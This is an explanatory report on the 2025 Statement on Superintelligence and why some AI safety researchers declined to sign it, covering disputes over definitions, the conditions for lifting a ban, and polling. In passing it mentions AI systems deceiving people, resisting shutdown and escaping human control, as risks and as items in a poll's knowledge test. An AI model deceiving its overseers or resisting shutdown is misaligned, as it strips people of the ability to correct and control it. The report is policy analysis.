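# Why some AI safety researchers declined to sign the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence

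## What the October 2025 statement asked for

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, published a one-sentence open letter called the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that such AI will be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Many AI safety researchers signed. Others did not, including some who had signed a 2023 warning that AI could drive humanity extinct. Those who declined objected to the statement's wording and the likely effects of a ban, and those employed by AI companies also had their careers to consider.

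### The sentence and its context paragraph

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), contains the full text of the statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place at least until two conditions hold. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The statement is 30 words long, according to CBS News in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. It contains no technical threshold, no date, and nothing about who would enforce the ban.

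A context paragraph precedes the sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who publishes as thezvi, reproduced the paragraph in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. It opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, followed by the complaint that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building, within the coming decade, a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No other definition of superintelligence accompanies the sentence. The paragraph then lists feared consequences, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and possible human extinction.

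The purpose, given in the last line of the paragraph, is to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. Researchers may privately oppose the rush while assuming that their colleagues are comfortable with it. A public list of names can correct that assumption even before anyone has drafted a law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, understood the statement this way. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it "basically common sense" and conceded that it is not a detailed policy proposal.

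The press release defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that, in Hardin's words, can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The difference between "most" and "essentially all" could be large in practice. A system that beat every living person at programming, mathematics and office work, but remained mediocre at persuasion and military strategy, might meet the press release's definition but not the one in the context paragraph. The signatories signed the stricter version, so a ban on those terms would apply to fewer systems, and later.

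Signers also disagreed about what kind of demand they were making. In the press release, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He regarded it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote that "experts want to ban it". Mowshowitz, who signed, read the statement narrowly, as saying that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. On this reading, ordinary AI development could continue. He added that the statement's most vocal critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so if they are right, a sensible version of the ban would barely affect the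 industry for some time.

### Launch, signers and the count

The statement was launched publicly on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared early that morning, and the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same date. Two other dates on the institute's website can mislead. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and the list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025, which may be when the institute began collecting names privately.

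The best-known scientific signers were Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Future of Life Institute deliberately sought a mix of other signers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and clergy from several churches. According to the institute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, so working at an AI company did not rule out signing. The institute released the names together with a US opinion poll.

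Reports from the first day differ on the number of signers. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* cited a Financial Times count of more than 800, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000. These counts probably come from successive versions of the list that the institute had assembled before opening it to everyone. By the evening of 22 October, the institute was announcing more than 15,000 signers.

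Mowshowitz recorded 32,214 signatures for the statement no later than 27 October. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reported over 50,000 in a newsletter published by 20 November. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter, which dates from about the end of that month. The latest total, 134,015, appeared on the institute's website on 12 February 2026. On 3 August, the same number appeared beside the text of an older open letter from the institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). A petition that gathered tens of thousands of names in its first fortnight is unlikely to have stopped gaining signatures entirely, so the institute may have stopped updating the counter. It is safest to treat 134,015 as a figure for February 2026.

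Totals of this size are weak evidence about AI safety researchers, because anyone can sign. The Future of Life Institute confirms e-mail addresses for its open letters, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared their signature. On launch day, the forum user plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that people could also sign through the campaign site Ekō, apparently with lighter checks, and that these signatures seemed to count toward the same total.

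### Two earlier letters

The institute had made a stronger demand before. On 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three texts compare as follows.

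| | 2023 pause letter | 2023 extinction statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Give the risk of extinction from AI global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments if a pause cannot come quickly | None | None |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until both conditions hold |
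| Signers | 31,810, including Elon Musk | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 134,015 by February 2026, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell |

Of the three, the pause letter is by far the most specific. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key actors. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A lab that complied on the day of publication could have resumed training on 22 September 2023. None of the big developers complied (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025).

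Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. He was glad at the time that it existed, but has since changed his mind. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if every such person had wanted that particular pause. He signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 statement. He places the 2025 statement between the other two because it asks for more than making the risk a priority but less than an immediate halt. The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison. It said that its own extinction statement was meant to establish agreement about the risk and the pause letter to obtain a specific policy on a fixed schedule, while the 2025 statement combined a broad consensus with a call for action.

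The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify who should impose it. CBS News described the letter as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, while most readers have assumed that governments would have to act. One commenter in the online discussion of the statement disputed that assumption, noting that in 1975 biologists held to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments without any law to compel them. The statement also sets no fixed duration. Somebody would have to judge whether scientists agree and whether the public has been won over before the prohibition could end, whereas a six-month pause ends automatically.

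The most telling difference is whether the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed them first, and the New York Times led with the same three men in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Meta's leaders did not sign that statement. Tegmark (2025), the institute's president, says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that he personally offered the October 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier labs and that none of them signed.

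Both statements aimed to create "common knowledge", in nearly the same words, but the 2023 statement was about how many experts take the severest risks of AI seriously, and the 2025 statement was about how many oppose the rush to build superintelligence. A chief executive can believe that AI might end in extinction and still think his own company should build superintelligence first because it is more careful than its rivals. He can sign the 2023 statement without changing his plans, but the 2025 statement would prohibit what its context paragraph calls the stated goal of companies like his. Tegmark welcomed this effect. He divides the AI safety community into a camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and a camp that does not want to race, and he notes that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups", which the 2023 statement did not.

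### Who counts as a decliner

In this report, a decliner is anyone who has said they would not sign, or whom someone else has reported as refusing. Few are known. The replies to Tegmark's post are among the main first-hand sources, and two people there state outright that they would not sign the text as it stands. One disagrees with the statement as a whole. He evidently works at OpenAI, since he invites colleagues there to message him. The other had signed the extinction statement and would gladly have signed this one if it had ended after its first condition. A third commenter, who leans towards the camp that would build superintelligence, offers to explain why people like him "don't reflexively sign onto these kinds of statements". All three were answering a post that told readers to pick a side, which probably drew out people with firm views and left the undecided silent.

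The chief executives' reasons for not signing are harder to determine. Tegmark is the only source for his offer, and his remark that none chose to sign could mean that they considered it and refused or that they never answered an e-mail. A later forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign because each had by then expressed a wish for a slower pace. The post is evidence that the three had still not signed, but it does not establish why.

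Some of the statement's most vocal critics are not safety researchers. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, argued against it at length on social media, but his arguments help explain why safety researchers declined to sign only where those researchers share them.

For everyone else, the only evidence is a missing name, which could have many causes. A researcher may have read the statement and rejected it, read it and not cared, never heard of it, or never been approached by the institute. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion could not get the statement's website to load on two successive days. Some researchers who did not sign may even agree with the statement. An employee of a top AI company told Tegmark that he would sign if he did not fear the effect on his career. He counts as having declined, although he has no evident objection to the text.

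A signature also doesn't prove full agreement. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that not all signers of the pause letter agreed with it completely, and that pranksters had added some people who never signed. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed the 2025 statement, though Mowshowitz reports that he would have written a different one, while the commenter who liked only its first condition did not sign.

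## The objection that its terms are undefined

The person from OpenAI who declined to sign and replied to Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, called the statement "vague, hard to operationalize" and predicted that basing laws on it would turn out badly. He says in the same comment that AI needs thoughtful rules, but he objects to using this statement as the starting point for them.

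He points out that people have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence, or on what it means to develop it as opposed to developing AI in general. The definition is easier to supply, because a legislature could adopt one, such as the wording in the statement's context paragraph. It would still have to decide which of AI companies' current work counts as developing superintelligence. Frontier labs train general-purpose models and have no separate method for making superintelligence. The same training run can improve a model's skill at programming, biology and persuasion. A way to train models with half the computing power would make next year's chatbot cheaper and, if the labs' hopes are right, also bring superintelligence closer.

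It is hard to say how many others declined for this reason. Tegmark writes that many people have asked him why the statement doesn't define its terms as carefully as a law would, but some of them may have signed anyway. The OpenAI employee appears to be the only decliner who has given vagueness as his own reason, and it is unclear from his comment whether he works on safety. Another commenter, who leans towards building superintelligence, also complains of vague calls for an international ban, but he is referring to the proposals of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book with Soares on the danger of superintelligence. He objects that those proposals lack diplomatic detail, rather than a definition.

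Dean Ball, the policy writer, has developed the objection furthest. By July 2026 he had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to a list of signatures that akrolsmir (2026) copied into *Pacing the Frontier* from an open letter by AI company employees. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a podcast debate released a month after the statement's launch, Ball argued that a ban requires a law, which must define what it bans. He thinks any definition broad enough to cover a dangerous system would also cover useful ones.

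Ball's example is a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doubts that it would pose the dangers Tegmark fears. A ban might cover this system if it used the press release's looser definition, but probably not if it used the context paragraph's. Legislators who wanted a safety margin would choose the looser definition. Ball says the law might in practice allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7.

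OpenAI has relied on a similar distinction without defining it. In a policy post excerpted in *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, the company wanted developers to stay free to build models below "a significant capability threshold", which it did not quantify. It reserved strict oversight for systems more powerful than any existing technology. If that was an acceptable way to open a policy discussion, an undefined term alone is a poor reason to reject the 2025 statement. But OpenAI proposed oversight above its threshold, whereas the statement's signers propose prohibition, and the threshold's location matters more when the rule is stricter.

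### Aim first, definitions later

Tegmark doesn't claim the terms are precise. He wants experts and legislators to settle the wording of laws and safety standards later, once the political will to ban unsafe superintelligence exists. He compares this with child pornography, where people broadly agreed that they needed some sort of ban before they worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. In an exchange with Ball that Mowshowitz reports, Tegmark made the same argument about child labour, saying people were right to call for an end to it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Mowshowitz adds that "ban" was also undefined.

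Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, defended the statement on similar grounds. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that people can usefully declare what they value before they know how to achieve it, because everyone can then see how many others care, and specific plans can follow. He also asked Ball why even the bad implementation Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing.

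Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was concerned about a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. But a permanent ban would need a definition of superintelligence as much as a temporary one would. Either undefined terms were not Ball's main objection in October, or, as Mowshowitz suspects, he would have opposed the permanent version too.

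The commenter who cited the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research as evidence that a ban need not be a law also listed voluntary standards against e-mail abuse, guidelines for protecting other planets from contamination by spacecraft, and the press's practice of not naming victims of sexual assault. These cases show that a profession can restrain itself without legislation, but not that it can do so without definitions. The e-mail standards are exact technical specifications, and an editor knows whether an article contains a name. A voluntary ban on developing superintelligence would leave each lab to decide whether its next model counted as superintelligence.

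Russell's remark that the statement is not a ban in the usual sense suggests an answer to the objection. If the signers want only adequate safety measures, regulators can specify those measures without defining superintelligence. Tegmark took this approach in Shapira's debate, saying that a law could require companies to convince independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape human control. He cited thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He argued that banning drugs that cause missing limbs would have been a foolish response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Drug regulators make the manufacturer measure all the side effects, and independent experts then weigh them against the benefits.

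Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban on superintelligence. The two do differ, since the signers call for a prohibition on development, while a drug company may make and study a new compound in the laboratory long before anyone approves it for sale. Tegmark's nuclear example is closer to what the signers call for, because he said a company must show that a reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years before building it. But engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its design, and nobody has a comparable method for a model that does not exist yet.

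Ball also doubted that an AI regulator would limit itself to preventing catastrophes. He expected that voters would soon want it to prevent job losses too, and that industries threatened by AI would use the licensing process to protect themselves.

### Judging a model before it exists

The comparison with child labour has the same weakness. Once legislators had settled whether the minimum age should be ten or fourteen, a mill owner could check a worker's age and know whether hiring her was legal. A lab often can't tell in advance whether it will break the law. It knows how much computing power and data it will use, and it can forecast some general measures of performance, but it discovers many particular abilities only by testing the finished model. Courts that judge child pornography also deal with material that already exists, but for signers who believe that a single superintelligence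 could kill everyone, a verdict after training comes too late.

Ball told Tegmark that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz agreed but was not convinced this was relevant. He has a point about signing, since a person can want something to stop without knowing how to identify every case of it. The difficulty is a stronger objection to the laws that might follow, which worried the OpenAI employee. Such a law would have to rely on something inspectors can measure before or during training, and any such measure is a rough substitute for the abilities people fear.

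Researchers at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted rules of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating the number of floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, that a developer uses to train a model. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they let a developer get a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

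The draft supports Tegmark's claim that experts can work out definitions after people have agreed on an aim. It also supports the concern that a workable rule would cover far more than superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither comes close to outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The agreement would let people keep using such models but ban training new ones on that scale.

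Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. This is reasonable if one shares their view of the danger. But Russell understood the 2025 statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, and someone who signed it on that understanding might be surprised if it were used to justify a ban on training models that companies had already released.

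### An automated AI researcher under three readings

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which may mean a system that can plan and run research projects with little human help. A law enacting the 2025 statement would forbid OpenAI to build such a system only if "the development of superintelligence" included building it.

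If the ban covers only a finished system that meets the definition in the context paragraph, OpenAI could legally build a machine that beats every human at AI research but not at negotiation or military planning, because that machine would not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI could then use it to design more capable successors, and would break the law only when one of them met the definition. The company would probably discover this when it tested the new model, after it had already committed the offence. Such a ban would not restrict ordinary AI development, but it would give the signers very little protection.

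Mowshowitz interprets the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being "the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to a result to carry responsibility for it. The ban's effect on OpenAI's automated researcher would then depend largely on how the company used it. If people reviewed the system's proposals and decided whether to start each new training run, the proximate cause would probably be one of those decisions, and OpenAI could lawfully build the researcher. If the system could design and train its own successors without human approval, switching it on might be the proximate cause.

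Somebody would also have to decide whether the chance was substantial. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% probability that the system could carry on AI research unaided. One thinks this research would have a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone stopped it, which makes the risk from the project 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The other puts that chance at 2%, which makes the risk 1%. These numbers are invented, but disagreements this large are common among people who study AI. An inspector who read all of OpenAI's code might still not know which forecaster was right.

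A ban on projects that *aim* at superintelligence would not require these forecasts, because it would depend on the developer's intentions. The context paragraph gives this interpretation some support, since its complaint is about companies whose "stated goal" is to build superintelligence. Under such a ban, OpenAI would be breaking the law if it intended the automated researcher as a step towards that goal. Courts routinely judge intentions, and they could use a company's public statements as evidence.

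But another company could build an identical system and describe it as a tool for discovering medicines. In June 2025 Meta opened a research facility called the Superintelligence Lab, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (2025). Meta could easily rename it. If courts looked past names and mission statements, they might find that the ban covered most of what frontier labs do, because the same general training serves both their next products and their long-term goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, apparently read the statement this broadly when he called it a "Stop AI" letter.

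Scher and colleagues would stop OpenAI's project whatever its purpose. They want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research, because they fear automated research could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Their draft treaty also removes the need to prove intent by presuming that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

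Two people could therefore sign the same sentence and disagree about whether it forbids a project that OpenAI has publicly scheduled. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign superintelligence* points out that signers can explain their understanding in a comment of up to 600 characters, but one signer's comment does not bind the others. This potential disagreement is the best evidence for the OpenAI employee's objection, because it concerns one of the most likely routes to superintelligence rather than a borderline case that legislators could safely leave until the end.

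### Whether ordinary development could continue

Mowshowitz relied on the critics' own forecasts when he claimed that a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for some years. The argument is fair against Krishnan, who by Mowshowitz's account does not expect even artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level) soon.

Mowshowitz's reassurance is a weaker reply to Ball. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, Ball said some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. But in the debate with Tegmark, he worried that a ban would also cover useful systems that he expects by about 2030 and considers less risky than Tegmark does. A regulator who shared Tegmark's view of the risk could block those systems. The reassurance therefore depends on the regulator sharing the critics' forecasts, and the people most eager to enforce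 a ban are the least likely to share them.

The labs' reports from 2026 make long forecasts harder to rely on. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The same month Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

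OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in appearing advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. People still direct the system and set the research priorities at OpenAI, and they supervise the work that Claude leads at Anthropic. Under Mowshowitz's interpretation, most of this work would probably remain legal.

But a regulator who applied his test in October 2025 could easily have approved nearly everything the labs were doing. A year later, that regulator would have to examine how the labs use AI in their own research and decide how much human supervision would keep that research from becoming a direct cause of superintelligence. By July 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considered a range of views reasonable on whether governments needed to intervene imminently to control the pace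 of AI development. If OpenAI is on course to meet its target, even his narrow version of the ban could begin to restrict the company's research before March 2028.

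## Objections to the conditions for lifting the ban

Even if legislators agreed on what to ban, they would still have to decide when to lift the ban. The signers wanted it to stay in place at least until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute did not specify who would judge either condition, which scientists count, how many could dissent from a broad consensus, or whether "the public" means one country's or the world's.

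The signers want the ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so a government could keep it in place even after they are met without contradicting the statement. The first condition requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not merely that they could. A researcher might believe that a reliable method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

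### The public's say

One commenter on Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* had signed the extinction statement but declined to sign the 2025 one. The commenter would have signed if the statement had stopped after the condition about scientists, but would not endorse making a critical decision by poll or vote. They distrust direct democracy, citing Brexit and their decades of living in California, where voters can pass laws directly by ballot.

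One commenter lists things that many people opposed but that the commenter considers clearly good: the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts, seatbelt laws, cars, unleaded petrol and microwave ovens. The commenter also argues that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and that societies have them because elites who understood the world better took a strong stance. The commenter supports consulting the public and responding to its fears, but rejects a rule that society may do only what people want. The commenter believes the world would be massively worse off if it had followed such a rule over the past few centuries.

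Without broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe, the ban would continue whatever the public thought. The objection to requiring public buy-in therefore concerns the case where scientists agree but the public remains hostile. The ban would then hold back a technology that might, if its promoters are right, cure many diseases, and people would die during the delay.

Another commenter replied that even once the risk of extinction is gone, people could have valid reasons for wanting or not wanting superintelligence, so humanity should have some collective say. The commenter added that the condition does not imply direct democracy and could be met through some other mechanism. The person who had declined to sign agreed that the text doesn't require direct democracy, but thought it the most likely way to find out whether people want superintelligence.

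The range of signers supports the reply. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark said that the first signatories had many different reasons for signing. Mullen, the retired admiral, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon was among those who feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts, and the clergy were concerned about human dignity. Scientists might one day be able to reassure Mullen, but they have no special authority on whether people should accept a life on handouts. A statement with only the first condition would therefore have offered Bannon and the clergy much less.

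The seatbelt laws support the decliner's argument less clearly than the vaccine does. Elected legislators passed them, and the same commenter says that representative democracy works better than direct democracy. If a legislature's vote counts as buy-in, the seatbelt laws would have met the condition. But few people would say that a law had "strong public buy-in" when most of the public opposed it. The phrase more naturally refers to public opinion, and on that reading the decliner's examples count against the condition.

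A different difficulty is that, under the ban, people would have to make up their minds about superintelligence before anyone had built it, relying on their experience of weaker AI and on what others told them. People who distrusted microwave ovens could change their minds after using one. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The reader exaggerates, because most people wanted a mobile phone despite a moral panic about them, but they decided that after phones were on sale.

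AI companies could also try to sway public opinion on lifting the ban. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls hearing people there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or it would get angry and not let them build it. One researcher who declined to sign worries that demagogues could turn the public against something good. A company with a large advertising budget could also win public support for something bad, although it would still have to convince scientists.

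Ball illustrated in the debate how much depends on the question being voted on. He imagined a law having the Supreme Court vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He said he wouldn't support the law but wouldn't be particularly concerned about the results. He would be concerned if union representatives and other interested groups voted on whether a model might be dangerous, eliminate jobs or harm the economy, because they might block a useful model that posed no risk of takeover. The scientists' condition is close to the narrow question about takeover, while the buy-in condition allows people to object on any ground.

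### Signers who doubted the conditions

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares much of the decliner's objection but signed anyway. In the comment beside his signature, he wrote that "progress shouldn't be subjected to a public veto" and that leaders who understand the situation may have to act boldly without public support. He still thinks the public is right to object to the race to superintelligence.

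Soares also objected to the first condition. He wrote that scientific consensus alone is not enough, any more than a consensus of alchemists in the year 1100 could have guaranteed a potion of immortality. Agreement among aircraft engineers is good evidence that a wing will hold, because they have a tested theory and a long record of wings that held or failed. The alchemists had neither. Soares considers the science of making superintelligence beneficial nowhere near mature, and experts in an immature field could all agree and be wrong.

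Experts could also have bad reasons for agreeing that superintelligence can be built safely. Frontier labs employ many of the people best qualified to judge, and would gain if the ban ended. The independent experts Tegmark wants would not have this conflict of interest, but they would rely on the same immature science. A small panel's approval might also fall well short of the broad consensus the statement requires.

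Another signer, the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, hesitated because the statement seemed to imply that building superhuman AI would be acceptable with some scientific consensus and public buy-in. He believes it would still be too dangerous in many such cases, but he signed because he "technically" agreed with the wording. The conditions are indeed only a minimum, but many readers will probably assume, as he first did, that the ban would end once both were met.

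The decliner and Soares raise nearly the same objection to the same clause, but only Soares signed. According to Mowshowitz, Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". Soares also calls the race to superintelligence suicidal. To someone who believes that, a badly chosen condition for ending a ban is a minor problem that people can correct later if they survive.

Several commenters under Tegmark's post argued similarly that there is no practical difference at present between people who never want superintelligence and people who want it only once it is safe. One pointed to PauseAI and Stop AI, two campaign groups that disagree about what should follow a moratorium but both want the moratorium first. Another commenter saw a possible difference, since people who hope for superintelligence eventually might oppose measures that made it very unlikely ever to be built. Even if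 there is no practical difference for now, the decliner's objection still applies, because a person who signs endorses the whole sentence, including a principle about public consent that the decliner thinks would have done great harm in the past.

### Ball's objection to "until"

In the debate, Ball explained more fully why a ban "until proven safe" worried him. He argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build at least big parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. A ban on development would therefore stop the experiments that scientists need before they can agree to lift it. If the law exempted one approved group to run those experiments, that group would have a monopoly, which Ball also considers dangerous.

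Kokotajlo was surprised that Ball would have stayed silent about a statement that said "never". He had imagined that the statement's drafters meant the "until" clause as a compromise to make the text more appealing to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Mowshowitz also expected most people to see the clause as conciliatory.

Kokotajlo probably thought the conditions made the demand milder, because they left open the possibility of building superintelligence one day. Ball was probably thinking about how the conditions would be administered. A declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence can be read as a statement of values, like the call to abolish slavery, but the word "until" suggests that somebody will set tests, examine the results and grant permission.

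The signers ask for consensus rather than proof, and scientists often reach consensus without certainty. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since never building it would also have large downsides. Ball himself noted that American aviation regulators require specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He asked what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. This question is the better part of his objection, because scientists who don't demand proof still need some evidence to reach consensus.

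How much evidence scientists could gather under a ban depends on what they can learn from weaker systems. One commenter on Tegmark's post, who leans towards building superintelligence, finds it deeply implausible that developers will get only one attempt and learn nothing useful from models just short of it. If the commenter is right, scientists could collect much of their evidence while a ban on superintelligence was in force. Otherwise, the decisive experiment would be to build superintelligence itself, which many signers want to prevent because it could kill everyone. Ball's objection is therefore strongest against a law that, to leave a wide safety margin, also bans the weaker models.

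### Whether the polls measure buy-in

For the poll that the institute released with the statement, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), it first described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition in the statement's context paragraph. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks, and many researchers' belief that superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts.

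*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait for proof that they can do so safely and keep it under control. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible", which the institute describes as support for the status quo. In the press release, Hardin left out "never" and gave 64% as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement.

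The omission matters because 30% of all respondents chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was confirmed safe. The 5% figure may also understate support for the status quo. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in", including about 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. That 11% could reasonably say they support the status quo too. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to count them, and everyone who was unsure, as opponents of a race.

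Bryson Gillette measured buy-in to development under current conditions, but the statement's second condition would matter when scientists already agreed that superintelligence would be safe. If all of the 34% then joined the 16% who are bought in now, support would reach 50%. If the 16% whom the firm classed as ambiguous also joined them, it would reach 66%. These totals are hypothetical, and some of those who answered "never" might also reconsider. If they did not, about two-thirds would be close to the maximum, and the institute has never said whether two-thirds is "strong" buy-in.

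The survey offers some evidence that opposition does not come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the test included AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, so high scorers had often learned something alarming. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46% supported development without restrictions.

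When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators, followed by independent scientific organisations and then the companies. They did not seem eager to decide the matter by popular vote. This supports the commenter's argument that a collective say need not mean direct democracy. The public might consent to a decision that it had left largely to experts.

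A later survey used wording closer to the statement's. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, "with strong public support". Of these, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat and 9% disagreed. The rest were not sure, a larger share than for the neighbouring principles, such as a requirement that operators be able to shut powerful AI down promptly. The question came under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", after several others about human control of AI, which may have encouraged people to agree.

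Both surveys are good evidence that most Americans oppose building superintelligence now, and the second suggests that most also support the statement's conditions. Neither shows how people would answer if scientists had declared superintelligence safe and a government asked whether to lift the ban.

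## Doubts that a ban could be enforced, and fear that it would breed secrecy

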